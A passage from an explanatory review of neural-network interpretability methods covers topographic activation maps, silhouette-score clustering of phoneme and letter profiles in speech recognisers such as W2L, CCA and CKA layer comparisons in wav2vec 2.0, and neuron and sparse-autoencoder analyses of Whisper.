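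Neurons are in the same places on every group's map, but their colours vary by group. Red means a neuron is more active than the baseline, blue means it is less active, and white means there is no difference. Each convolutional filter has only one place on the map, so its colour shows the average of its profile over all positions.

### Measuring the quality of a map

Krug and colleagues compared 11 ways to arrange the neurons. They judged the most promising ones by how much blurring or shrinking changed the map, and by the number and size of its coloured regions. UMAP followed by particle swarm optimisation performed best overall.

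Krug's thesis adds a measure called size-weighted convexity. For the set $K$ of connected regions of one colour, it is

$$\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{R\in K} \frac{\text{area of } R}{\text{area of the map}}\times\frac{\text{length of the convex hull of } R}{\text{perimeter of } R}$$

The convex hull is the outline that a rubber band would form around the region, so the last fraction is close to 1 for a compact region and smaller for a ragged one. If the map has both red and blue regions, the final score is the average of the two colours' scores. Krug chose this measure because its ranking of a few hand-drawn maps came closest to the expected one.

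On this measure, UMAP was the best starting point for a simple network trained on handwritten digits. For a convolutional network, principal component analysis (PCA), an older and simpler method, had a better average score than UMAP over 100 repetitions. Krug still prefers UMAP because it did well for both networks. The scores varied considerably between repetitions, even with PCA, which always gives the same starting positions.

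These scores measure only how a map looks. An entirely red map would score 1, while one split neatly into a red half and a blue half would score 0.5. When Krug coloured each filter by its maximum value instead of its average, the maps turned mostly red and scored highly, but conveyed little information. For digits in random positions, maps also scored higher without alignment than with it, although the unaligned profiles were less informative.

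The number of neurons affects both the map and its score. With few neurons, the map has little detail, so Krug gave the digit networks 128 filters per layer, more than the task required. The thesis recommends comparing maps of different groups only within one layer.

### Tests with wrong labels and with faces

The maps can help find mislabelled data. In a collection of clothing pictures, Krug and colleagues relabelled 90% of the T-shirts in the test set as trousers. They drew separate maps for the correctly and incorrectly classified pictures with each label. The map for misclassified "trousers" closely resembled the one for correctly classified T-shirts, which revealed the labelling error.

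In another test, they relabelled 90% of the zeros in the training set of handwritten digits as ones. The network then misclassified many zeros in the correctly labelled test set, but the map of these zeros looked much like the map of the zeros it classified correctly. This means the network responded similarly to both groups but had learned the wrong label for most of the zeros.

The researchers knew which labels they had changed, and an ordinary table of labels against predictions would also reveal errors on this scale. The maps can also suggest labelling errors where there are none. For both sneakers and ankle boots, correctly and incorrectly classified images had similar maps, although nobody had changed their labels. Krug and colleagues attribute this to the network's difficulty in telling the two kinds of shoe apart.

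The face test used VGG16, a pretrained image network, and FairFace, a collection of portraits labelled by age, gender and race. For the thesis, Krug randomly selected 500 pictures from each category and compared their maps in layers 6 and 18 with those of randomly chosen groups.

The maps for men and women were almost exact opposites, which always happens when baseline subtraction is used with only two groups. The strength of the colours is more informative. In layer 6, the colours were about as strong as for the random groups, but in layer 18 they were clearly stronger, which suggests that the deeper layer distinguishes between men and women. For age, the layer 18 maps changed gradually from the youngest group to the oldest.

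In layer 6, each of the dataset's seven race categories had a distinct map. In layer 18, the maps for the Black and Indian categories were very similar, as were those for East Asian, Southeast Asian and Latino Hispanic. The 2022 paper had found the Black and Indian categories particularly similar in layer 6, but the thesis describes only a small region that the two share in that layer. So conclusions drawn by eye can differ even for the same layer of the same network.

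Such differences show that a system built on VGG16 could learn to discriminate against people, because the activations contain the necessary information. Krug stresses that they do not show that it would. The maps also do not identify the cause of a difference, which could be anything that varies between the groups' photographs, such as the lighting.

These tests of topographic activation maps all used images. For speech recognisers, Krug relied on cluster maps. Topographic maps of W2L would have to reduce each filter's activations over 103 time steps to one colour. Averaging over time would give the same colour to a filter that responds just before the burst of a /t/ and one that responds equally strongly just after it.

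## Does a recogniser trained on letters form phonemes?

W2L learned to transcribe TIMIT's sentences as letters and never received a phoneme label. It may still have learned to identify phonemes as a step towards the letters. A network that has recognised a /k/ only has to choose between "c", "k" and "q", while a network without this step has to learn every sound that each letter can stand for. But the training error depends only on the letters, so the network doesn't have to identify phonemes. In 2018, Krug used profiles to find out whether a letter recogniser learns phonemes.

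"Learning phonemes" can mean responding differently to /s/ and /z/, or responding similarly to both because they are fricatives. Clusters of profiles are evidence of similar responses, but poor evidence of whether the network can distinguish the members of a cluster.

### Networks trained on phoneme labels

Earlier studies looked inside feed-forward networks trained to output phonemes. These networks pass each input through their layers once and keep no memory of previous sounds. In *Exploring how deep neural networks form phonemic categories*, Nagamine, Seltzer and Mesgarani (2015) analysed single neurons and whole layers in one such network. They asked whether neurons were selective for phonetic features, that is, whether they responded differently to sounds with and without a given feature. The features included manner of articulation (for example, whether the speaker blocks the air or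 lets it out through the nose) and place of articulation (where in the mouth the speaker narrows or blocks the airway).

Neurons were already selective for manner and place of articulation in the first hidden layer, and the selectivity became more explicit in deeper layers. Nagamine and colleagues compare this with the human auditory system, where researchers had recently found a similar organisation by phonetic features.

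They also found that neurons selective for the same feature responded to different examples of it. A profile hides this difference because it averages over the examples. Suppose each of four neurons outputs 1 for a different quarter of the recordings of /s/ and 0 for the rest. All four have a value of 0.25 in the profile of /s/. The profile correctly shows that they respond to /s/, but not that each responds to different recordings of it.

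A later paper by the same researchers, *On the Role of Nonlinear Transformations in Deep Neural Network Acoustic Models* (2016), reports that the layers' transformation of the sound becomes more nonlinear with depth and makes phonemes easier to tell apart. In *Understanding the Representation and Computation of Multilayer Perceptrons* (2017), Nagamine and Mesgarani wrote the network's whole calculation for each input as a single linear function.

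This is easiest to see in a network that sets negative results to zero. For any one input $x$, some neurons are active and the rest output zero. If we leave out the constants, a network with one hidden layer then computes

$$y = W_2\, D(x)\, W_1\, x$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the weights of the two layers and $D(x)$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active neuron and a 0 for every inactive one. Suppose two hidden neurons compute $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_2 - x_1$, and the output adds them up. For the input [3, 1], only the first neuron is active, and the network's function is $x_1 - x_2$. For [1, 3], it is $x_2 - x_1$. Both inputs give an output of 2, but through different functions. Nagamine and Mesgarani found that their networks formed prototypical functions in this sense, which together covered the variation within each phoneme class.

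In *Exploring how phone classification neural networks learn phonetic information* (2018), Bai, Weber and colleagues used a network with a narrow layer, similar to Wingfield and colleagues' bottleneck, and found that the layer's few values were specific to phonetic categories.

All of these networks learned from phoneme labels, so their neurons were, unsurprisingly, more selective for phonemes in layers closer to the output. A letter recogniser learns to output letters instead, so phonemes might be clearest in its middle layers, before it converts sounds into spelling.

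### Phoneme patterns in the input profiles

The input profiles give some initial evidence that recognisers trained on letters form phonemes. In both the LibriSpeech network that Krug and Stober studied in 2020 and the later W2L, the profiles of /AA/ and /AE/ have the formants typical of those vowels, and the profile of /T/ has the sudden drop in energy typical of a plosive.

An input profile averages spectrograms, not activations. Anyone could calculate a very similar average without a network by using TIMIT's hand-made labels. The network only determines where each excerpt is centred and which parts of the average the saliency mask shrinks. The formants in these profiles therefore show that the recordings contain formants, and the mask shows that the output is sensitive to energy in those places. The profiles don't show whether the network groups sounds into phonemes, which depends on its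 hidden layers.

### Phonemes in the deep layers of the LibriSpeech network

The LibriSpeech network has 11 layers and outputs letters. Its phoneme labels came from the separate word-to-phoneme model, which was trained on a pronouncing dictionary. Krug clustered the profiles of letters and phonemes in 2018, and Krug and Stober repeated the analysis in 2020 with aligned and masked profiles. Both times, the clusters matched phonetic categories from layer 10 onwards. The phoneme clusters also showed finer subcategories than the letter clusters.

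In their 2020 analysis, Krug and Stober used silhouette scores to look for the layer that best represents phonemes. They cut the tree at five thresholds, from the 75th to the 95th percentile of the distances, and averaged the scores so that the result would not depend on one threshold. They expected the scores to improve with depth, but the phoneme score fell from the spectrogram to layer 5, then rose to its highest value at layer 9. The clusters in layer 9 were large and did not separate phonetic categories. The categories appeared in layer 10, where the score was lower.

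Krug and Stober suspect that the drop comes from the number of neurons, because layers 10 and 11 are much wider than the others. (A closely related network they described in 2018 had layers of 256 and 2,048 neurons.) They conclude that the scores cannot be used to locate the layer where phonetic categories emerge, and that similarity between phonemes is not the strongest influence on how the neurons respond.

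The change in width also complicates the positive finding, because the categories become visible just where the layers become much larger. The clusters are consistent with two explanations. The network may need ten layers to group sounds that belong together, or a wider layer may preserve distinctions that a narrow one has to compress.

### A test with phonemes at a known depth

A method for finding phonemes in a network is hard to judge without knowing where the phonemes are represented, and the transfer-learning networks were meant to solve this problem. Their first five layers come from the phoneme recogniser W2P_shallow, whose sixth and last layer computes each phoneme's score as a weighted sum of layer 5's activations at a single time step. Layer 5 must therefore contain the information that W2P_shallow used to tell phonemes apart. If the silhouette score measures how well a layer represents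 phonemes, it should be high at layer 5 of the transfer-learning networks, and higher than at layer 5 of W2L.

*Analyzing and Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition* reports layer 5 scores, averaged over four thresholds, of 0.15 for W2L_TL_frozen, 0.16 for W2L_TL_finetuned and 0.09 for W2L. The difference is in the expected direction, but it depends on the threshold. At the 93rd and 96th percentiles, the scores of the transfer-learning networks rose sharply from layer 4 to layer 5. At the 87th and 90th, W2L scored higher than either. The researchers recommend trying several thresholds instead of relying on one.

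The averages are also weak evidence for the prediction. The largest gap between any two of the networks was at the output rather than at layer 5, with W2L scoring 0.31 and W2L_TL_frozen 0.21, and nobody had predicted it. If a difference of 0.10 can arise without a known reason, so can one of 0.06 or 0.07.

Part of the gap at layer 5 arises because W2L's score fell between layers 4 and 5. The researchers call this fall a coincidence, because they trained W2L from scratch and layer 5 had no special role in it. If so, that part of the gap is a coincidence too. The two transfer-learning networks also aren't independent evidence, since W2L_TL_finetuned started as a copy of W2L_TL_frozen. Training several networks of each kind from different random starting weights would show how much the scores vary by chance.

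### One large cluster or several small ones

The researchers also examined the clusters at the 96th percentile, where the scores had changed most. In W2L_TL_frozen, layer 4 had two main clusters, and layer 5 had a single large one with small distances between its members. They took this as a sign of good phoneme encoding, reasoning that the layer spreads the phonemes evenly, so it can tell each one from all the others and no subgroup stands out.

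In W2L, both layers had several distinct clusters, and one in layer 5 contained most of the vowels. The researchers took this as a sign that W2L had learned broader concepts of similar sounds.

Each interpretation is reasonable by itself. A layer can separate phonemes without grouping them, as in the worked example, where extra neurons made all the phonemes easy to distinguish and the silhouette score dropped. But if one large cluster and several clusters both count as success, it is hard to say what failure would look like. A layer that had learned nothing about phonemes would give them all nearly the same profile, so the profiles would also form one large cluster with small distances.

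The profiles leave out how much the activations vary within each phoneme, so the distances between them cannot distinguish a layer that spreads phonemes evenly from one that mixes them up. If two phonemes have profiles 2 units apart and each excerpt lies within 0.1 of its own phoneme's profile, the layer separates them perfectly. If the profiles are 10 units apart but the excerpts scatter by 20, the layer hardly separates them.

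The favourable interpretation is believable for W2L_TL_frozen because there is independent evidence for it: W2P_shallow's output layer predicted phonemes from layer 5. W2L has no such output. One could train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the phoneme from the layer's activations, on layer 5 of both networks and compare its accuracy on new recordings.

The clusters in W2L also changed a lot from one layer to the next. Layers 4 and 5 had the same number of clusters, but 35.4% of all phoneme pairs shared a cluster in only one of the two layers. Two unrelated ways of dividing 60 phonemes into equal clusters would disagree on about 36% of pairs if there were four clusters and about 20% if there were eight. W2L's clusters were not equal in size, so neither figure applies exactly, but a change of 35.4% is large enough that a phonetic category found in layer 5 may not have been there in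 layer 4.

### Phoneme groups in W2L

The best evidence that W2L formed phonetic categories comes from layer 5 at the 87th percentile, the threshold that gave phonemes their highest score in that layer. One cluster included the nasals /n/, /ng/ and /eng/. Another contained the fricatives /s/, /z/, /sh/ and /zh/. A third consisted only of the plosives /k/, /p/, /b/ and /g/, and three more held mainly vowels and vowel-like sounds such as /l/ and /y/. Most of the closures also clustered together. Krug named the clusters after the categories over-represented in them and labelled one "mixed".

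The categories are incomplete. The plosive cluster is missing two of the six English plosives, /t/ and /d/. The nasal /m/ is not grouped with /n/, and the fricatives /f/ and /th/ are not grouped with /s/.

Some of these groups could reflect spelling instead of sound, because W2L was trained to output letters. All four fricatives in the cluster can be spelled with an "s", as in "sea", "dogs", "sugar" and "vision". The three nasals in their cluster are all written with an "n", and /m/, which is not, falls outside it. Each English vowel letter stands for several vowels, which could lead a model trained on letters to treat vowels alike. But spelling does not explain why the syllabic "n" at the end of "button" is outside the nasal cluster, or why /k/, /p/, /b/ and /g/, whose spellings have little in common, are grouped together. The plosive cluster is therefore stronger evidence that W2L groups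 phonemes by sound. It does not show that training produced the grouping, because plosives already resemble one another in the spectrogram.

In the output layer, W2L's phoneme clusters no longer matched any phonetic category, and only the pause was clearly separate from the rest. *Analyzing and Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition* points out that if phonemes and letters corresponded closely, each phoneme would strongly activate one letter's output neuron, and the phonemes would cluster as the letters do. But /k/ can be spelled "c", "k" or "q", so its output-layer profile mixes several letters. The poor clusters at the output are therefore consistent with W2L switching from representing sounds to representing spelling somewhere after layer 5.

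Letters showed nearly the opposite pattern. In layer 5, the similarities between them were hard to interpret, and "r" was most similar to "a", "o" and "u". This may be because an English "r" sounds somewhat like a vowel and often follows one in the same syllable, as in "car", "for" and "fur". In the output layer, all the vowel letters formed one cluster, and the letters typical of hissing sounds formed another.

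Pairs that sound alike, such as "p" and "b" or "t" and "d", were far apart in the output layer. The researchers suggest that distances in this layer reflect certainty, so W2L may give "p" and "b" very different outputs because it distinguishes them easily.

This would also explain why letters had higher silhouette scores than phonemes in every layer except the last two. The exception surprised the researchers, since one would expect a letter recogniser to represent letters best at its output, but a good letter recogniser should have a low letter score there. If it were certain of every letter, it would activate a different output neuron for each, and all the letters would be equally far apart. No letter would then be closer to its own cluster than to any other, so the silhouette score would be 0.

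### The letter "j" and other outliers

The highest letter score in W2L was at layer 5, at the 96th percentile. This does not mean that layer 5 represents letters best, because the cluster map has "j" in a cluster by itself and all the other letters together in one large cluster. W2L predicted "j" for only 160 of the roughly 330,000 excerpts, and the researchers suspect that its rarity produced the high score.

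Arithmetic supports them. Layer 5 has 26,368 activations per excerpt. If each activation has a variance of 1 within a group, the average of $n$ independent excerpts typically lies at a distance of

$$\sqrt{\frac{26{,}368}{n}}$$

from the group's true average. For 160 excerpts this is 12.8, and for 16,000 it is 1.3. Chance alone therefore moves a rare letter's profile about ten times as far as a common letter's, usually in a direction that takes it away from all the others. The real error for "j" is probably larger, because the excerpts overlap and many of them may come from the same few words.

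A simple control would be to treat 160 random excerpts of a common letter, such as "e", as a separate letter. If this group also formed its own cluster, the isolation of "j" would not be due to how W2L represents "j".

The same problem may affect the transfer-learning test. Layer 5 of W2L_TL_frozen also had one large cluster and a good score at the 96th percentile. The rarest phoneme, /eng/, is at the edge of the phoneme cluster map, just as "j" is at the edge of the letter map. The researchers noticed that the two maps look alike, but they interpreted the phoneme map as good phoneme encoding and the letter map as an artefact. They mention that the distances between letters were much larger than those between phonemes. That difference is real, but multiplying all the distances by the same number doesn't change the silhouette score.

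| Network and layer | Groups | Silhouette score | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech network, 9 | phonemes | highest of all layers | large, no phonetic categories |
| LibriSpeech network, 10 | phonemes | lower than in layer 9 | phonetic categories |
| W2L, 5 | phonemes | lowest of all layers (0.09 on average) | nasals, fricatives, plosives, vowels |
| W2L, 12 | phonemes | 0.31 on average | the pause apart, no phonetic categories |
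| W2L, 5 | letters | highest of all layers | "j" apart from the rest |
| W2L_TL_frozen, 5 | phonemes | 0.15 on average | one large cluster |

In this table, the layers with recognisable phonetic categories have low scores, and layers without them have the highest scores. *Analyzing and Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition* concludes that the score alone cannot identify meaningful layers but helps to choose which ones to inspect. Even that seems generous, because anyone who had inspected only the layers with the highest phoneme scores would have missed the categories in both networks.

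### Why the two networks seem to disagree about depth

Phonetic categories appeared at different depths in the two networks, even though the networks have similar designs and the same task. In the LibriSpeech network, the categories appeared from layer 10 of 11. In W2L, they appeared in layer 5 of 12 and were gone at the output.

| | LibriSpeech network | W2L |
|---|---|---|
| Training speech | LibriSpeech audiobooks | TIMIT sentences |
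| Layers | 11 | 12 |
| Phoneme labels | translated from spelling | made by hand |
| Profiles | sorted (2018), aligned and masked (2020) | aligned and masked |
| Thresholds | 75th to 95th percentile (2020) | 87th to 96th percentile |
| Phonetic categories | layer 10 onwards | layer 5, not layer 12 |

The saliency mask is an unlikely cause, because the categories appeared at layer 10 both with and without it. Krug's 2018 profiles of the LibriSpeech network used neither a mask nor alignment, while Krug and Stober's 2020 profiles of the same network used both.

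The phoneme labels are a better candidate. Both analyses of the LibriSpeech network took their labels from spelling, so the groups may partly follow the letters. Layers close to the output respond similarly to sounds that lead to the same letter, so phonemes with shared spellings would cluster there even if the network had stopped distinguishing sounds. TIMIT's labels record the sounds the speaker made, regardless of spelling, and with these labels the output layer showed no phonetic categories.

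The training data may matter too. W2L overfitted badly, so its deeper layers may have learned to recognise particular sentences, which would leave general sound categories only in the middle layers. LibriSpeech is about 200 times larger than W2L's training set, so a network trained on it has much less opportunity to learn particular sentences. *Untangling in Invariant Speech Recognition* (Stephenson et al.) studied other speech recognition networks and found that words and phonemes became easier to separate in later layers, while differences between speakers disappeared. This pattern fits the LibriSpeech network better than W2L.

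The disagreement may also be smaller than it appears. For W2L, the researchers describe the clusters only in layers 4, 5 and 12, which they picked because of their scores. Phonetic categories could be just as clear, or clearer, in layers 6 to 11. The two networks' phoneme scores also follow a similar course at first. The LibriSpeech network's score falls from the input to layer 5, and W2L's is lowest at layer 5. The clearest conflict is at the output, where the LibriSpeech network still had phonetic categories and W2L did not.

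One could test the effect of the labels without training a new network. This would mean running the LibriSpeech network on TIMIT's recordings and grouping its activations twice, once by the hand-made phoneme labels and once by phonemes translated from the spelling. If the categories stayed in layers 10 and 11 with both sets of labels, the cause would have to be the network or its training data. If they moved to the middle layers with the hand-made labels, the earlier result would be due more to spelling than to sound.

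## Comparing activations in Whisper and wav2vec 2.0

The results from Krug's networks do not establish how deep in a speech recogniser phonetic categories form. Researchers have studied the same question in wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper, but mostly without using activation profiles.

Profiles compare one layer's activations across groups of inputs that the analyst chooses. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) and centred kernel alignment (CKA) compare a whole layer with another layer, or with outside data such as spectrograms or word labels. A sparse autoencoder splits a layer's activations into learned features, each active for only some inputs, so the analyst does not have to choose the groups beforehand.

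### Canonical correlation and kernel alignment

Suppose we run the same $n$ inputs through two layers and write the activations into two tables, $X$ and $Y$, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. We then subtract each column's average. The layers may differ in size, and neuron 5 of one has no natural partner in the other, so CCA compares weighted sums of neurons. It looks for the weights $w_1$ and $v_1$ that make the sums $Xw_1$ and $Yv_1$ correlate most strongly. It then looks for another pair of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier sums from its own layer, and continues until it has one pair for each of the $p$ neurons in the smaller layer:

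$$\rho_i = \max_{w_i,\,v_i}\ \mathrm{corr}(Xw_i,\ Yv_i) \qquad\qquad \mathrm{CCA}(X,Y) = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_i$$

Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) replaces the plain average with one that gives more weight to the sums that account for more of the layer's activity.

CKA compares how similar the inputs are to one another in each layer, much as representational similarity analysis does. With the simplest measure of similarity, the product of two inputs' activations, it comes down to

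$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}X\rVert^2}{\lVert X^{\mathsf T}X\rVert\ \lVert Y^{\mathsf T}Y\rVert}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Both measures have a maximum of 1, but they can disagree completely. Here are two imaginary layers with two neurons each:

| Sound | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| /s/ | [10, −1] | [1, −10] |
| /z/ | [10, 1] | [1, 10] |
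| /t/ | [−10, −1] | [−1, −10] |
| /d/ | [−10, 1] | [−1, 10] |

In both layers, the first neuron separates fricatives from plosives and the second separates voiced sounds from unvoiced ones. The CCA score is 1, because each neuron in layer A correlates perfectly with its counterpart in layer B. The CKA score is 0.02, because the sounds with similar activations in one layer differ from those in the other. In layer A, /s/ is 2 units from /z/ and 20 from /t/, while in layer B it is 20 units from /z/ and 2 from /t/.

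CCA gives the same score after any reversible linear mixing of the neurons, including making one of them ten times stronger. CKA stays the same only under rotations (which include reordering the neurons) and multiplying the whole layer by one number. One argument for CCA is that the next layer can undo any such mixing with its own weights, so two layers that differ only in this way could serve the same purpose. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) replies that training depends on the strength of the activations, and that networks trained from different random weights tend to share their strongest patterns. CCA is therefore better for studying what information a layer contains, and CKA for studying which sounds it represents as similar.

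Kornblith and colleagues tested CKA, PWCCA and plain CCA on ten image networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Each layer of one network should be most similar to the layer at the same depth in another. CKA identified that layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 11.1% for PWCCA and 1.4% for plain CCA. On transformers, whose layers all have the same width, every measure did reasonably well.

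### When unrelated layers look alike

CCA is not a useful measure of similarity when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, because some weighted sum of the neurons can then match almost any set of values across those inputs. Kornblith and colleagues prove that every similarity measure unaffected by invertible linear transformations of the activations has this problem.

The usual form of CKA also becomes unreliable, though for a different reason. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, cite an approximation for the score of two tables of unrelated random numbers. If both have $P$ columns and $N$ rows, it becomes

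$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{P}{P+N+1}$$

Two layers filled with random numbers, each the size of W2L's layer 5 (26,368 activations), would score about 0.998 when compared through 61 phoneme profiles.

Murphy and colleagues found the same effect when they compared two image networks with brain recordings. Shuffling the brain responses so that they no longer matched the pictures hardly lowered the CKA scores. A corrected version of CKA gave zero for shuffled and random data. With the responses in the correct order, it gave a small similarity for fMRI and none for MEG, so nearly all of the original similarity had come from the shape of the data.

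The correction leaves some problems. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) shows that one can often change the CKA value substantially without changing the network's behavior much. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) notes that the score also depends on duplicated and redundant neurons. A high or low CKA value is therefore weak evidence about what a network does.

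### Sounds and words in the layers of wav2vec 2.0

*Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model* (Pasad, Chou and Livescu, 2021) uses CCA to compare the layers of wav2vec 2.0 with several kinds of outside data. It covers models with 12 and 24 transformer layers, before and after fine-tuning for speech recognition. CCA is a reasonable choice here because the layers have at most 1,024 activations per time step and the comparison uses thousands of speech samples.

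Activations were averaged over the middle third of each phoneme in a LibriSpeech recording, because neighbouring sounds blend in at the edges, and over the full length of each word. Unlike a profile, each average comes from a single recording, so differences between speakers remain.

They used PWCCA to compare the layers with mel spectrograms and with GloVe, a set of word vectors calculated from text, in which words with similar uses have similar values. For phoneme and word labels, they first sorted the activations into clusters and then calculated the mutual information between cluster $c$ and label $y$:

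$$I = \sum_{c,\,y} p(c,y)\,\log\frac{p(c,y)}{p(c)\,p(y)}$$

The mutual information between cluster and label is zero if the cluster gives no information about the label, and highest if the cluster determines the label. Kornblith and colleagues object to using mutual information to compare layers, because a layer can scramble its input without losing any information. Clustering first largely avoids this objection, because it keeps only information that affects the distances between activations.

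| Information | Compared with | 12-layer model | 24-layer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acoustic | mel spectrogram | last convolutional and first transformer layers | last convolutional and first transformer layers |
| Phonemes | phoneme labels | layers 6–7 | layers 11 and 18–19 |
| Word identity | word labels | much like phonemes | layers 12–18 |
| Word meaning | GloVe | layers 7–8 | layers 14–16 |

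wav2vec 2.0 receives the raw waveform, so its early layers must have learned something close to a mel spectrogram. After that, the activations become less similar to the output of the convolutional layers, then more similar again towards the top. Pasad and colleagues compare this to an autoencoder, a network that reproduces its own input. The pattern makes sense because the model is first trained to identify hidden stretches of sound from their surroundings.

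In the 24-layer model, phoneme information dips around layers 13 to 17, where word information is highest. A model of the same size trained on 960 hours of speech instead of 60,000 has no dip, so the amount of data seems to cause the dip.

A layer's phoneme score can peak even if that layer does not identify the phonemes. Self-attention can raise the score by moving information about a phoneme into the phoneme's time steps from elsewhere in the recording, or lower it by spreading that information over other time steps. In either case, the total phoneme information in the layer might not change.

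The evidence that the activations encode word meaning is modest. On standard tests of word similarity, the best layer did better than spelling comparisons and word vectors based mainly on sound, but worse than GloVe. *Cluster Assignments in Soft Targets Shape Speech Representations* (2026) cites a later study by Choi, Pasad and colleagues with its conclusion in the title, *Self-supervised speech representations are more phonetic than semantic*.

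### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning trains the model to output letters with CTC, which is also how Krug trained W2L. Pasad and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed the top layers most. These layers no longer became more similar to the input, and information about word identity increased in layers 19 to 24. Phoneme information did not increase consistently, which fits the evidence from W2L that a letter recogniser needs little phoneme information near its output.

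The researchers suspected that the pre-trained top layers were a poor starting point for recognition. To test this, they replaced those layers' weights with random ones before fine-tuning the 12-layer model. With only ten minutes of transcribed speech, resetting the top three layers reduced the word error rate from 49.0% to 44.1% on clean recordings. With one or ten hours, resetting the top layer lowered the error rate by about half a percentage point. Their prediction from the layer comparison was therefore correct, at least when transcripts were very scarce.

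### Eleven models compared

In *Comparative layer-wise analysis of self-supervised speech models*, Pasad, Shi and Livescu (2022) extended the study to 11 models. They calculated the CCA weights on some of the samples and the scores on others, so that a high score could not come from overfitting. They also included a network with random weights. Its activations changed little from one transformer layer to the next, so the rise and fall in the trained models comes from training and not from the architecture alone.

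The depth of the peak depended on what a model had learned to predict, so phoneme information has no single normal depth in speech models. Wav2vec 2.0 learns to identify the output of its own convolutional layers, and its phoneme and word information peaks in the middle layers. HuBERT has a similar design, but it learns to predict which cluster a masked stretch of sound belongs to, using clusters calculated from a middle layer of an earlier version of the model. In HuBERT and its relatives, the information is concentrated nearer the top. An early version of HuBERT was trained on clusters of MFCCs instead, and its phoneme information peaked in a lower layer.

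To check whether these scores were useful, the researchers trained small recognisers and sentence classifiers on each layer's activations. Layers that scored higher for word information generally performed better, with an average rank correlation of 0.90. A single intermediate layer often worked as well as a learned mixture of all the layers. Layers 22 and 24 of the larger wav2vec 2.0 model were exceptions, as they scored 0.6 for phonemes but recognisers built on them failed to train.

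*An Empirical Analysis of Speech Self-Supervised Learning at Multiple Resolutions* (2024) uses the same kind of CCA on 7,000 samples of words and phonemes. Recent work on Whisper and audio language models (speech encoders combined with large language models) relies more on methods that examine individual neurons, learned features or parts of the model.

### Listening to Whisper's neurons

Reid (2023), in *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper*, looked for what single neurons represent in Whisper tiny, the smallest Whisper model. Reid searched 10,000 two-second clips for those that activated a neuron most, then raised the volume where its activation peaked. This makes it easier to hear which part of a clip the neuron responds to.

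Reid lists the first 50 neurons of one encoder layer, 40 of which have a label. Of these labels, 37 are speech sounds, such as "m", "w" or "th", two are noise, and one is a microphone turning on. The labels are one listener's impressions, and Reid does not test whether other people would choose the same ones or whether a neuron is active every time its sound occurs.

Reid also played clips that excited a neuron less strongly. One neuron that had seemed to respond only to "sh" also responded to "ch" and "j", and another responded to both "c" and "g". Reid calls these neurons polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, but the sounds in each group are related. English speakers make "sh", "ch" and "j" in nearly the same place in the mouth, and the hard "c" and "g" differ mainly in voicing. So each neuron might equally well be detecting one broader phonetic category.

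Whisper's self-attention lets every time step use the whole 30-second input, but Reid found that the encoder mostly uses nearby sound. When each step was restricted to the nearest 75 steps (1.5 seconds) on either side, much of one clip's transcript stayed intact, although the opening words were missing and several others changed. With 50 steps the transcript began to repeat itself, and with 10 it was empty. A single clip is weak evidence, and information can still travel beyond the window by passing through several layers.

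In another test on the same clip, Reid replaced half a second of the encoder's output with its output for silence. The words "answer hot questions" disappeared from the transcript, and the rest stayed the same. The decoder therefore seems to get each word from a short stretch of the encoder's output.

The decoder represents each word or piece of a word by a list of numbers, called its embedding. Reid found that words with neighbouring embeddings were similar in meaning, as in text-only language models, or in sound. The neighbours of "rug" included "lug", "mug" and "tug". This suits a recogniser, which has to choose between words that sound alike. But these words also share most of their spelling, so rhymes with different spellings, such as "blue" and "shoe", would be a better test of similarity in sound. Some neurons in the decoder's first layer responded to topics such as food or ordinal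 numbers.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds groups

Labeling neurons one at a time works only if each neuron has a single meaning. A layer can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of activations. For example, a layer with two neurons might represent hissing as [1, 0], nasal sounds as [−0.5, 0.87] and bursts as [−0.5, −0.87]. The first neuron's activation changes for all three, so it does not identify the sound on its own.

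A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such combinations. It has an encoder that turns a layer's activations $x$ into feature values $f$, and a decoder that turns these back into an approximation $\hat x$ of the activations:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad\qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ keeps the few largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2$, so the autoencoder has to learn features that describe each activation pattern well using only a few at a time.

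In the two-neuron example, suppose the autoencoder has learned the three combinations, uses them as both encoder and decoder weights, and can keep only one feature. For the activations [−1, 1.74], it calculates about −1 for hissing, 2 for nasal sounds and −1 for bursts. It keeps the 2, and the decoder returns 2 × [−0.5, 0.87] = [−1, 1.74]. The autoencoder learned this combination without labels for nasal sounds, because the combination occurs often in the data.

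Each feature of a sparse autoencoder groups together all the moments in the recordings at which it is active. The analyst then has to work out what these moments have in common, by listening to them or comparing them with labels. Unlike a profile, which starts from a label, this method finds groups in the activations first, and the analyst labels them afterwards. It can reveal groups that nobody thought of, such as microphone clicks, but the analyst may name them wrongly.

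Reid trained small sparse autoencoders on Whisper tiny and found features for "r", "n" and "p". *AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, 2026) trained them on a much larger scale, for all 12 encoder layers of both Whisper-small and HuBERT-base, using about 2,800 hours of speech, music and other sounds. Each autoencoder has 6,144 features, eight times the number of neurons in the layer. About 50 features are active at each time step.

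### Do the same features come back?

If the features belong to the speech model, a second autoencoder with different random starting weights should find them again. Aparin and colleagues counted two features as the same if they were active at largely the same moments. For features $a$ and $b$, this overlap is

$$\chi(a,b) = \frac{\text{number of moments when both are active}}{\text{number of moments when at least one is active}}$$

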